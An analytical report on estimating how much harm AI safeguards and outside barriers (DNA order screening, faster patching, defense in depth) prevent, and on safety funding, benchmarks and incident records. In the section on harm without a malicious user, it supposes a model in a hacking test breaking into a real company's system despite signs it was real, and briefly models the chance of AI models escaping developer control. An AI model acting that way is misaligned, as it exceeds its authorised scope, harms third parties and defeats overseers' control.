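Anterola and colleagues then ask how low exposure has to be to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year. Dividing 1 by 67.9 gives a maximum exposure of about 1.5%. For a limit of $500 million, the maximum is 0.74%.

The 1.5% target depends almost entirely on assumptions, including every guess behind the $67.9 billion. It falls as the estimate of total cybercrime damage rises. It would be 7.4% if total damage were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, and 0.7% if it were $1 trillion. The $1 billion limit is also an imperfect match for this calculation. It comes from SB 53, a California law on catastrophic AI risk, which applies it to the damage from a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from a huge number of small crimes.

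Whether any form of access stays under the limit depends on the multipliers, which the paper calls "uncited author priors." Vetted access passes at $0.32 billion, but it would fail if the true multipliers were a little over three times as high. The multipliers for filters oddly imply that filters work better against state hackers than against beginners. Reversing the order of these multipliers would lower the total for filtered access from $39.3 billion to about $33.5 billion, still far above the limit.

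A more serious problem is that the multipliers leave out the alternatives available to attackers. The same paper estimates that earlier, less capable models would add $49.9 billion in harm. If those remain available, keeping Mythos Preview away from every attacker would reduce the added harm only from $67.9 billion to $49.9 billion. No safeguard on that one model could therefore bring AI's total contribution below $1 billion. Bringing Mythos Preview's own contribution of $18 billion below $1 billion would require exposure to fall to 5.6%, not 1.5%. Anterola and colleagues recommend using the calculation as a list of what an auditor would have to measure, and it is still useful for that.

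### Should a company be judged by its marginal risk?

In the earlier example of 100 attackers, AI adds 20 units of harm to a baseline of 100. Suppose three companies offer equally useful models without safeguards, and attackers can switch freely between them. If only one company adds a perfect safeguard, its attackers move to the other two models and total harm stays at 120, so the safeguard has zero coverage. If all three companies add one, harm falls to 100, so the safeguards together cover 16.7% of the total harm.

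Several companies have written this logic into their safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that, as of October 2025, at least six of 13 published frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because the added risk "attributable to us would be small." OpenAI's policy had a similar clause with more conditions: the company would have to rigorously confirm the rival's position, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

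The case for this approach rests on the drawbacks of safeguards, which refuse some honest users and take up engineers' time that could go to other work. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, keeping the safeguard doesn't make anyone safer, and the company may lose customers to a less careful competitor. A company deciding how to spend its next million dollars on safety needs to know how much harm the money would prevent.

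The problem with this argument is that all three companies can make it at once. Each can point to the other two and be right about its own effect, while the 20 units of harm continue and nobody is responsible for them. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible company would then set the standard for the industry. They also describe a slower version, in which many companies each make a small change that looks acceptable by itself. If ten companies each raised total risk by 2%, it would rise by 22%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the clauses for tying safeguards to industry practice instead of an absolute level of risk. It also found that six of the 12 companies it assessed made little or no visible attempt to show that their safeguards keep risk acceptable.

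One company's safeguard usually makes some difference, even when a competitor's model is less guarded. Williams and colleagues argue that it would make no difference to misuse only if attackers knew about the less guarded model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because attackers can combine the models' different strengths. To conclude that its safeguard makes no difference, a company would also have to assess a competitor's abilities and safeguards from outside, and companies struggle to assess even their own.

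The estimate of zero may also be too low. One company's safeguard could make the others more likely to follow, through example, regulation or an agreement, and part of the joint 16.7% would then count toward its expected effect. If its decision has a 10% chance of leading the other two to follow, it prevents an expected 1.7% of total harm, about half of the 3.5% in the original example. A test of the company's own model would not detect this effect.

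### Ways to share the responsibility

The marginal effect of a company's safeguards is what would change if that company acted alone. Deciding whether the company has done its part requires a different rule, and several are possible.

The strictest rule is to hold every contributor responsible for the whole harm. Williams and colleagues compare AI companies to the owners of five asbestos mines who all employed the same worker. Exposure at any two mines is enough to cause the disease, so each owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each owner liable. Under this rule, no company can avoid responsibility by pointing to its competitors, but a company with a hundred users could face the same claim as one with a hundred million.

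The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the harm among companies by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could have released their models. With three equal models, whichever comes first adds all 20 units and the others add none, so each company's share is 6.7. If one model would add 20 units on its own and two weaker ones would each add 10 on their own, the strongest model's share is 13.3 and the others get 3.3 each. Removing only the strongest would prevent 10 units, and removing only one of the weaker models would prevent none. The shares add up to 20, but calculating them requires an estimate of harm for every combination of models.

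A simpler method is to divide the harm by use. A company whose models handle 40% of the AI-assisted attacks would be assigned 40% of the added harm. This method rewards a company for driving attackers away, even if they only move to a competitor. It also doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can count how often attackers use them.

A common minimum standard avoids dividing anything, because each company has to meet the level of protection that would keep harm acceptable if every company met it. Anterola and colleagues favor common minimum thresholds partly because they reduce the pressure to match a careless rival. Coverage of this kind currently has a large gap. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk apply to certain closed models and apparently not to open ones. A standard that leaves out open models, the most convenient substitute, would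 mostly delay attackers by however many months open models lag behind closed ones.

Marginal effect is the right measure for choosing where to spend money this year, provided the company counts its influence on others. It is a bad test of whether the company has behaved responsibly, because in the three-model example all three would pass while the harm continued.

### Harm without a malicious user

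All of these estimates assume an attacker who wants help and can go elsewhere, but some AI harm has no attacker. A chatbot may give bad medical advice or reinforce a user's delusions, and a filter for criminal requests won't catch it because the user didn't make one.

A model can also do damage while carrying out a legitimate task. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking ability on a practice network and tells the model that everything it can reach is simulated, but someone has mistakenly left the network connected to the internet. The model breaks into another company's system and continues its task despite signs that the system is real.

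A misuse filter wouldn't stop a model from breaking into a real system during a hacking test, because the people giving the instructions are running a legitimate test and have asked it to hack. Banning accounts or vetting customers wouldn't help either. Measures that could prevent the break-in include cutting the test environment off from the internet, stopping a model when it reaches an outside system, and training it to take signs of a real target seriously. If incidents like this became a large part of AI-related cyber damage, misuse safeguards would cover a smaller share of that damage, even if they stopped every criminal.

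Competitors' behavior also matters less for accidents. A criminal blocked by one model looks for another, but when a company stops a test from reaching the internet, the test doesn't move to another company. Williams and colleagues point out that accidents probably increase with the number of people exposed to a risky model, so a company that lowers its protections adds harm whatever its rivals do. The same is true of a model that escapes its developer's control. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be 1.99%, and making either model safe would remove about half of that risk.

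## How much would barriers outside the AI model prevent?

A barrier late in a harm pathway acts on every attack that gets that far, whether or not the attacker used AI, so its coverage can exceed AI's attributable share. For example, if banks held every large transfer to a new account for a day, victims would have time to notice a fraud. The hold would protect people who fell for a chatbot-written message as well as those who fell for a phone call or a message copied from an old template.

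In the earlier example of 100 attackers, perfect safeguards on every AI model would prevent 20 of the 120 units of harm, or 16.7%. If the bank hold stopped 30% of all the harm, even after some criminals found other ways to get paid, it would prevent 36 units.

A late barrier prevents more harm than perfect AI safeguards if the fraction it stops is larger than AI's attributable share, so outside barriers have the biggest advantage where AI adds least. If AI accounts for 12% of cybercrime damage, as Anterola and colleagues estimate, a late barrier has to stop more than 12% of the damage. In Righetti's model of lone biological attackers, AI's share is about 85%, so the barrier would have to stop more than 85% of attacks.

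### What forecasters expect from two barriers

The best-known estimate for biology comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then made new forecasts assuming that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza.

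Finally, they assumed two kinds of barrier were also in place. The most capable AI models would have to stay closed and be protected against jailbreaks, and major economies would require companies that sell DNA to screen their customers and orders.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Unconditional forecast | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
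| The same AI, with both barriers | 0.4% |

The two barriers together remove 0.85 percentage points of risk. That is 68% of the total risk of 1.25%, and this share is the estimate of coverage. The same reduction is 89% of the 0.95 points that the assumed AI ability adds, but that figure measures only how nearly the barriers would cancel out the effect of AI.

Both percentages are approximate because they compare medians. Suppose one expert's estimate fell from 0.4% to 0.3%, another's from 1.25% to 1%, and a third's from 5% to 0.4%. The median would fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, which suggests a reduction of 68%, but two of the three experts would expect the barriers to remove a quarter of the risk or less.

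The 0.3% is a forecast for 2028 that includes whatever help from AI the experts expected by then, so it doesn't quite describe a world without AI either. It also includes laboratory accidents, which neither barrier is designed to prevent. If accidents made up 0.2 percentage points of the risk in every scenario, the risk of a deliberate attack would fall from 1.05% to 0.2%, a reduction of 81%.

The 0.4% applies to both barriers together, so it can't show how much either would achieve alone. Suppose model safeguards remove some of the risk that AI adds, and DNA screening then removes some of whatever risk is left, including the baseline. Very different combinations would bring the total down to 0.4%:

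| Part of AI's added risk that model safeguards remove | Part of the remaining risk that DNA screening removes |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 26% |
| 89% | None |

The survey's combined figure is not enough on its own to support an AI company's claims about its safeguards or a DNA company's claims about screening, though either could cite it. The AI measure also goes well beyond what one company can do. Capable open-weight models are already available, so applying the 0.4% to the present assumes a restriction that doesn't exist.

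The size of the added risk is uncertain too. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts may therefore have been slow to anticipate AI progress, though a test score is only weak evidence about the risk of an epidemic.

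A 2026 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked forecasters about the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The generalists predicted the results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing how little AI had helped, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. A doubling would put AI's attributable share at 50%, compared with 76% for the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%. The two answers don't conflict, because the questions assumed different abilities, but a lower share would strengthen the case for barriers that also stop attackers without AI.

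### What a DNA seller can check

Biologists routinely order custom DNA by submitting a sequence to a company that builds it. Companies that screen orders compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, staff can refuse the order and report it.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) argues that the supply of synthetic DNA is currently the most valuable place to intervene. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity projects, wrote it for IFP, a US think tank. They and research partners assessed more than 200 other points on the pathway, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way to engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic needs synthetic DNA. An order for DNA also reveals far more about its purpose than an order for a pipette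 or a request to a chatbot for a persuasive email.

There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. Screening DNA orders therefore covers none of the recorded harm, like a chatbot filter on virology requests, and the case for it depends on expected future harm. The absence of known cases also helps explain why some companies don't screen. Checking a customer with a human reviewer costs about $14 on a typical order of $70 to $210, and the benefit goes almost entirely to other people. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost to $1.18 with no loss of accuracy, which would make cost a much weaker reason not to screen.

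### What US law requires

The US government published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and later made screening a condition of research funding, but an executive order in mid-2025 overturned that requirement, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The White House issued a replacement on November 5, 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

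The new policy will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The suppliers also have to check who their customers are, tell the authorities about suspicious orders, and store their records for eight years or more. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

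NIST's testing improves on the 2024 version of the rules, which relied on suppliers to declare that they screened orders. But the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a lone attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. It can reach these buyers only indirectly, if suppliers decide to screen everyone instead of running two systems. The policy "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders," but NTI points out that it has no mechanism to enforce this.

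The indirect effect could still be substantial. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could spread screening to other countries without a treaty. As of June 2026, the EU and New Zealand had introduced screening legislation, and the UK had named mandatory screening a priority.

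*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, includes comments from specialists, who mostly welcomed the US policy but had reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder and hopes that suppliers will extend screening to all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts whether NIST will get enough money for the work it must do in a short time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules cover only new benchtop machines and merely encourage manufacturers to buy back old ones.

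Congress could close the gap for private buyers. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. A House bill is also pending, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them. NTI wants a combined bill to cover every company that sells in the US market, whoever the buyer is.

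Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA companies signed too, so the support isn't limited to AI companies, for which it is convenient to recommend a barrier that another industry would have to run.

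### Why market share is not coverage

About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the US and 11% in the EU. IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These figures count companies, so a large supplier and a small one have the same weight.

The share of synthetic DNA sold by companies that screen orders would not measure how much of the harm screening covers, because attackers choose where to buy. If those companies made 95% of sales, the other 5% could still supply every attacker. How much screening prevents depends on whether attackers can tell which companies screen, and on what happens to them after a company refuses their order.

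In the invented example below, screening companies catch 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who doesn't know which companies screen picks one at random. After each refusal, half of the attackers give up or get caught, and the rest try again. If b is the chance that any one order is refused, the fraction of attackers stopped in the end is:

(b / 2) / (1 − b / 2)

With 80% of companies screening, b is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and the formula gives 56%.

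| Companies that screen | Attackers stopped if they choose at random | Attackers stopped if they know who screens |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the US share) | 13% | 0% |
| 70% (about the share of the US, China and the EU) | 46% | 0% |
| 80% (IFP's target) | 56% | 0% |
| 100% | 82% | 82% |

The benefit grows faster as more companies join. Going from 10% to 20% of companies stops another 5% of attackers, while going from 80% to 90% stops another 12%. IFP built a more detailed model with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande and found a similar pattern. That model also includes people who never place an order because they fear getting caught. In it, patchy screening achieved almost nothing, but results improved rapidly once more than 50–60% of companies screened.

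Follow-up after a refusal matters as much as the screening. If no attackers in the example gave up or got caught after a refusal, all of them would eventually succeed, even if every company screened. If 90% gave up or got caught, instead of half, meeting the 80% target would stop 70% of attackers instead of 56%. Screening therefore depends heavily on reporting to the police, which a test of detection software would not measure.

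IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison supports keeping attackers uncertain, but it overstates the value of low coverage. If 2% of cars have transmitters, a thief who steals 50 cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one that has one, whereas someone who wants to start an epidemic may need to succeed only once.

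The US policy also makes it harder to preserve the needed uncertainty about which suppliers screen. IFP warns against publishing lists of companies that screen, but the government will maintain a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. Buyers need the list to follow the rules. It won't remove all the uncertainty, because some suppliers that aren't on it will still screen voluntarily. A law that covered every supplier would largely avoid the problem.

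There is little public evidence on detection. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that two of four screening programs robustly detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and that upgrades improved the other two. But a good program helps only if the company uses it and acts on the result. Tests with realistic orders come closer to measuring whether companies do this, and those IFP cites showed that screening across the industry was inadequate. Researchers have sensibly kept several of these studies private to avoid revealing weak points, so outsiders can't replace the 90% in the example with a measured rate.

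Even a measured rate would apply only to attacks that depend on ordered DNA. If those made up 80% of the expected harm from deliberate biological attacks, stopping 56% of them would cover about 45% of that harm. Screening also wouldn't prevent natural epidemics or most laboratory accidents.

### Faster patching

Software updates that fix, or patch, known flaws are a comparable barrier to cyberattacks. They block attackers who rely on those flaws, whether or not the attackers use AI. In Verizon's data for 2025, 31% of breaches where the entry method was known began with an exploited flaw. Patching could have prevented at most that share, because some of those flaws had no patch when the attackers used them.

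To estimate coverage, suppose that a patch existed in 80% of these cases, that faster work would have installed it in time in two thirds of those, and that 40% of the attackers it shut out got in another way, perhaps with a stolen password:

31% × 0.8 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 10%

Sophos's survey attributed 18% of ransomware attacks to exploited vulnerabilities, so the same assumptions give 6% for ransomware. The estimates by Anterola and colleagues imply that safety filters on one very capable public model would prevent about 5% of all cybercrime damage. The comparison is rough because one figure is a share of breaches and the other is a share of dollar losses, and both rest on guesses. Still, an ordinary improvement in maintenance could plausibly prevent as much harm as the filters.

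The 10% figure depends on companies in general patching faster. If only one company does, attackers may target a slower one instead, just as they can switch from a guarded chatbot to an unguarded one.

AI also affects how much patching can prevent. Suppose 10% of the attacks on a newly announced flaw used to come in the first week. A company that patched a week after the announcement would avoid the other 90%. If AI speeds up attackers so that 60% of attacks come in the first week, the same company avoids only 40%. To get back to 90%, it has to patch much sooner, and AI may help it do that. A barrier outside the model can stop attackers who don't use AI, but its coverage depends on how much AI helps attackers and defenders.

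### When two barriers fail together

If an attacker has to get past several barriers, no single one needs to stop everyone. Security specialists call this defense in depth. IFP recommends it for biology because some attackers would get through even if 90% of DNA suppliers screened orders.

A second barrier helps only to the extent that it stops people who got past the first. Suppose model safeguards and DNA screening each fail against 26% of attackers. If the failures are independent, both fail against 0.26 × 0.26, or about 6.8%, of attackers.

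Now suppose that 80% of attackers are unskilled and 20% are skilled. Each barrier fails against 10% of the unskilled and 90% of the skilled, which still averages 26%. Both barriers fail against 1% of the unskilled attackers and 81% of the skilled ones:

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 17%

So 17% of attackers get through, two and a half times as many as if the barriers were independent, even though each barrier performs as well as before when tested alone. Nearly all of the attackers who get through are skilled. Adding a third barrier with the same weakness would lower the figure only to 15%, whereas three independent barriers would let through less than 2%.

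For two barriers with failure rates f₁ and f₂, the general formula is:

P(both fail) = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two failures. It is 0 when the failures are independent and about 0.53 in the example with skilled attackers. If exactly the same people got past each barrier, ρ would be 1 and the second barrier would stop nobody else. If the barriers failed against entirely different people, ρ would be negative and nobody would get past both.

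Besides skill, a shared credential could be another source of correlation. IFP favors one that would let researchers prove their legitimacy once and then use both AI systems and DNA suppliers. This would spare honest researchers repeated checks and could expose suspicious patterns that no single company would see. But anyone who obtained the credential dishonestly would have a better chance of passing both barriers. A designer would have to weigh that risk against the better detection.

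A developer that tests only its own safeguards can't estimate ρ. Testers would have to run the same simulated attackers against both barriers and record which ones get past each. Without that data, multiplying the two failure rates will probably underestimate how often attackers get past both, since skill and persistence tend to help at every barrier.

Measures that limit the damage after an attack don't depend on identifying the attacker. Gronvall calls DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. If such measures halved the deaths from every epidemic, they would halve the harm done by the 17% who got past both barriers, as well as the harm from epidemics that begin naturally or in a laboratory accident.

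## Does safety spending go where the harm is?

Chatbot filters, DNA screening and faster patching all compete for money and staff. To check whether the money goes where the harm is, an analyst needs spending and harm broken down by the same types of risk. Only fragments of either breakdown exist. Foundations publish their grants, governments announce programs, researchers publish papers, and companies listed in the US describe their risks to investors.

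AI companies' spending on their own safeguards is much harder to see. It includes the salaries of safety staff, the computing cost of running classifiers on every request, and the revenue lost when a filter blocks a legitimate customer. The total could easily exceed everything philanthropists give.

Some of the spending that companies announce is for helping outsiders. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidized access to the company's cyber models, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reported a much smaller commitment to a research network. These sums don't mean that OpenAI puts 500 times as much into cyber defense as into protecting children, because part of the $1 billion is the company's own product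 at a discount. If access with a list price of $100 costs OpenAI $20 to provide, giving away access with a list price of $1 billion costs it $200 million. Neither sum covers the filters on OpenAI's own models.

Access programs are hard to count as spending. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026) offers the GPT-Rosalind model to vetted developers and US government partners who work on pandemic preparedness. The program's value depends on what they build with the model, and may bear little relation to the program's cost.

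### What philanthropists fund

*Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI*, a July 2026 white paper the Paris Peace Forum produced with the French AI safety center CeSIA, maps who pays for independent research on AI and hacking. It estimates that each year, about $1 of philanthropic money goes to AI safety and security research for every $400 the world invests in making AI more capable.

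That ratio doesn't match the paper's footnote, which compares hundreds of billions of dollars with about $200 million. Even $200 billion would make it 1,000 to 1. But the $200 million looks too low. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list from a platform that funds AI safety projects, shows eight funders giving about $566 million in 2025, with some double counting. Against $200 billion, that is about 350 to 1, so the headline ratio may still be roughly right. The ratio leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety work, so it isn't safety's share of all spending on AI.

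Philanthropic giving is also growing fast. The funders on Manifund's list expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times the 2025 total. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to give $1 billion of that, which it intends for catastrophic risks in general and not only for AI. Coefficient supplied 72% of the 2025 total, so the split of philanthropic money between risks largely reflects one organization's judgment. Its public database omits a $160 million grant that it announced in July 2026.

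Very little of this money has gone to research on AI-enabled hacking. AI safety donors mostly funded work on how models behave, while cybersecurity donors funded the protection of communities and infrastructure. The largest cybersecurity donor, the Hewlett Foundation, closed its $160 million program in 2023. Paris Peace Forum calls the area between the two fields "near-empty" and says that, until recently, AI-cyber work was barely identifiable in foundations' totals. In July 2026 Hewlett pledged $100 million over five years to a new program on emerging technology and security, whose first priority is AI-enabled threats to critical infrastructure. That averages $20 million a year, some of which will go to other topics.

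The amounts on the map can't be added together, as Paris Peace Forum warns. Coefficient's $330 million is its total AI grants up to 2023, while the $100 million from Craig Newmark Philanthropies is a 2022 pledge for civil cyber defense. Other entries are multi-year programs or single calls for proposals. Some commitments aren't in cash, such as the computing "valued at $250 million" that Nvidia promised to UK research on the safety of AI agents.

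The Paris Peace Forum is recruiting funders for a joint program on AI and hacking, so it has a reason to emphasize the gap. But it complains mainly about how the money reaches researchers, not how much there is. Researchers told it that funders frame their calls around either AI or cybersecurity, and that reviewers from one field undervalue work that draws on both. An American funder said that going from a call for proposals to payment takes about five months at best. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in early 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete unaided doubles every 4.7 months. Researchers funded to study today's models may therefore have to study much stronger ones by the time the money arrives.

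### Public money

Governments spend far more on cybersecurity than philanthropists do, but they rarely pay outsiders to study how AI changes attacks. In June 2026, Germany approved an AI security institute, which so far funds no external research. Japan's institute tests models and runs attack exercises but commissions no outside work. In the US, CAISI evaluates models and the National Science Foundation funds university research, though the foundation's budget is under pressure. The UK offers several grant schemes, some open to researchers abroad. Canada's research council and signals-intelligence agency jointly fund work that researchers can publish.

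How spending is classified can change these totals a great deal. Italy has earmarked up to €1 billion in venture capital for AI and cybersecurity companies, more than all the philanthropic giving on Manifund's list for 2025. Counting that as safety spending would make Italy appear to be one of the world's largest funders of AI safety.

Biosecurity has the same problem on a larger scale. The US government spent about $24 billion on it in 2023. Philanthropists worldwide gave very roughly $1 billion a year around then, mostly for vaccines, disease surveillance and research on how pathogens cause illness. About 4% of the philanthropic money, or $40 million, went to work aimed at catastrophic pandemics, and DNA screening probably received less than $10 million. The total differs 600-fold depending on whether one counts only the $40 million, which leaves out vaccines that would save lives in an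 AI-assisted attack, or the $24 billion, which includes a great deal of work that would exist without any concern about bioterrorism.

A new funder could soon change how money is spent in both fields. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has made "AI Resilience" one of its three priority programs. According to Manifund, the foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. The program covers biological and cyber defenses, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. By November 1 the foundation had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders couldn't tell how it had divided the money between these areas. It has been more open about its health program, for which Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million in grants and named projects that would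 receive them, such as open datasets on how the body absorbs drugs.

### What researchers study

Research papers are easier to sort by subject than budgets are. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities and classed 1,178 (12.5%) as work on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, had declined. The study found gaps in healthcare, finance, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, false answers and copyright.

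A paper count is a crude measure of effort because one paper may take two people a month and another fifty people a year, and a company may keep its best security work secret. The choice of measure also affects how neglected safety looks. Safety's 12.5% share of papers is 50 times its share of spending, which the Paris Peace Forum reports as one dollar in 400. This is partly because most of the money invested in AI buys chips and buildings, which add to spending but not to the paper count.

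*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Of these, 81% test only for known risks with prepared prompts, and 68% rely on single exchanges. A single-exchange test would miss a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions over several weeks. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm.

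### From a failure rate to expected harm

Turning a benchmark's failure rate into expected harm requires estimates of how often the situation arises and how bad the result is. Yu and colleagues show two ways to do this. The simpler one accounts only for how often people make each type of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and take the shares from a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. Their printed results give violence the share for sexual content and vice versa, so the last column here is recalculated.

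| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Requests the model fulfills, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The refusal rates are all above 80%, but the values in the last column vary 800-fold. Sexual content has the highest value even though the model refuses it more often than violence. A developer that looked only at refusal rates would work on violence first. Starting with violence might still be the right choice, because this method treats an explicit story and a plan for an attack as equally bad.

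The second method adds severity by estimating what failures would cost. Yu and colleagues work through copyright violations on a platform with 1,000 daily users and 3.65 million queries a year:

1. About 1% of real queries follow known jailbreak patterns, which makes 36,500 a year.
2. In a benchmark test, GPT-4 Turbo gave in to 0.6% of jailbreaks that asked for copyrighted material. At that rate, the platform would have 219 failures a year.
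3. US courts receive about 3,900 copyright cases a year, while rights holders send roughly 2 million takedown notices. If 0.2% of failures likewise ended in court, the platform would face 0.44 cases a year.
4. A typical award is $31,591, so the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000.

They present this estimate only as an order-of-magnitude illustration, and two of its steps could change it substantially. The first assumes that every jailbreak is an attempt to get copyrighted material, because no data exist on the real proportion. If one in 20 is, the cost falls to about $700. The last step averages the logarithms of past awards, which gives a typical award. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which is higher because of a few enormous awards. If the logarithms follow a bell curve with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary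 average is about $400,000 and the expected cost is about $180,000.

The result also measures the cost to the company rather than the losses of the people whose work its model copied. In this example, more than 99% of the failures never reach a court, so they add nothing to the result, however much the writers lost. The calculation has no baseline either, although some users could have found the same text on a pirate site without the model.

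The method is more useful for comparing products. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers who describe a suicide attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the researchers assume that ChatGPT accounts for 59% of teenagers' use of AI for mental-health advice and Claude for 3%. After also weighting by severity and by how far each response fell short, they estimate the potential harm from OpenAI's model at about 14 times that from Anthropic's. These are estimates of exposure, not injuries, but they suggest that the same improvement would help many more teenagers if OpenAI made it.

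### What incident databases record

Incident databases record harm that someone has reported. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three public databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. AI models labeled the incidents by type of risk, and their labels agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 100 incidents.

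Malicious use accounts for 43% of the incidents (3,828) and failures of the AI system itself for 13%. The rest involve discrimination, privacy, misinformation, unsafe reliance on AI, and social or economic effects. More than half of the recorded incidents are therefore of types that a filter for criminal requests isn't designed to prevent. But this breakdown doesn't exactly separate misuse from intended use, because the malicious category includes surveillance, and a government that spies on its citizens with a surveillance system is using it as intended.

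A type of incident can account for a very different share of incidents than of harm. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Each counts as one incident. A fraud campaign with thousands of victims may also count as one, because the databases treat an ongoing episode as a single event.

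The databases depend on media coverage, and two thirds of the 9,001 incidents come from one that groups news reports automatically. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that this overrepresents large, English-speaking companies and the kinds of harm that journalists cover. Journalists are more likely to report a strange reply from a famous chatbot than yet another scam email written with AI. In 2025 alone, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, more than twice the number of incidents these databases recorded worldwide in over ten years. Some database entries are also unproven allegations.

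Other harm never reaches a journalist because nobody knows that AI was involved. Even when the use of AI is obvious, the product may be unknown. In 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, the records list no organization that provided or deployed the system. Those records can't show whose safeguard failed, or whether the model had any safeguards.

### What companies tell investors

Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether companies had warned investors about the risks behind these incidents. US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers sorted incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, then compared each incident with the company's filings before and after it. They could do this for 1,901 incidents.

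For 950 of the incidents, or half, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The company disclosed it both before and after in 845 cases, only after in 99, and only before in 7. Half is the average over ten years, but the share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

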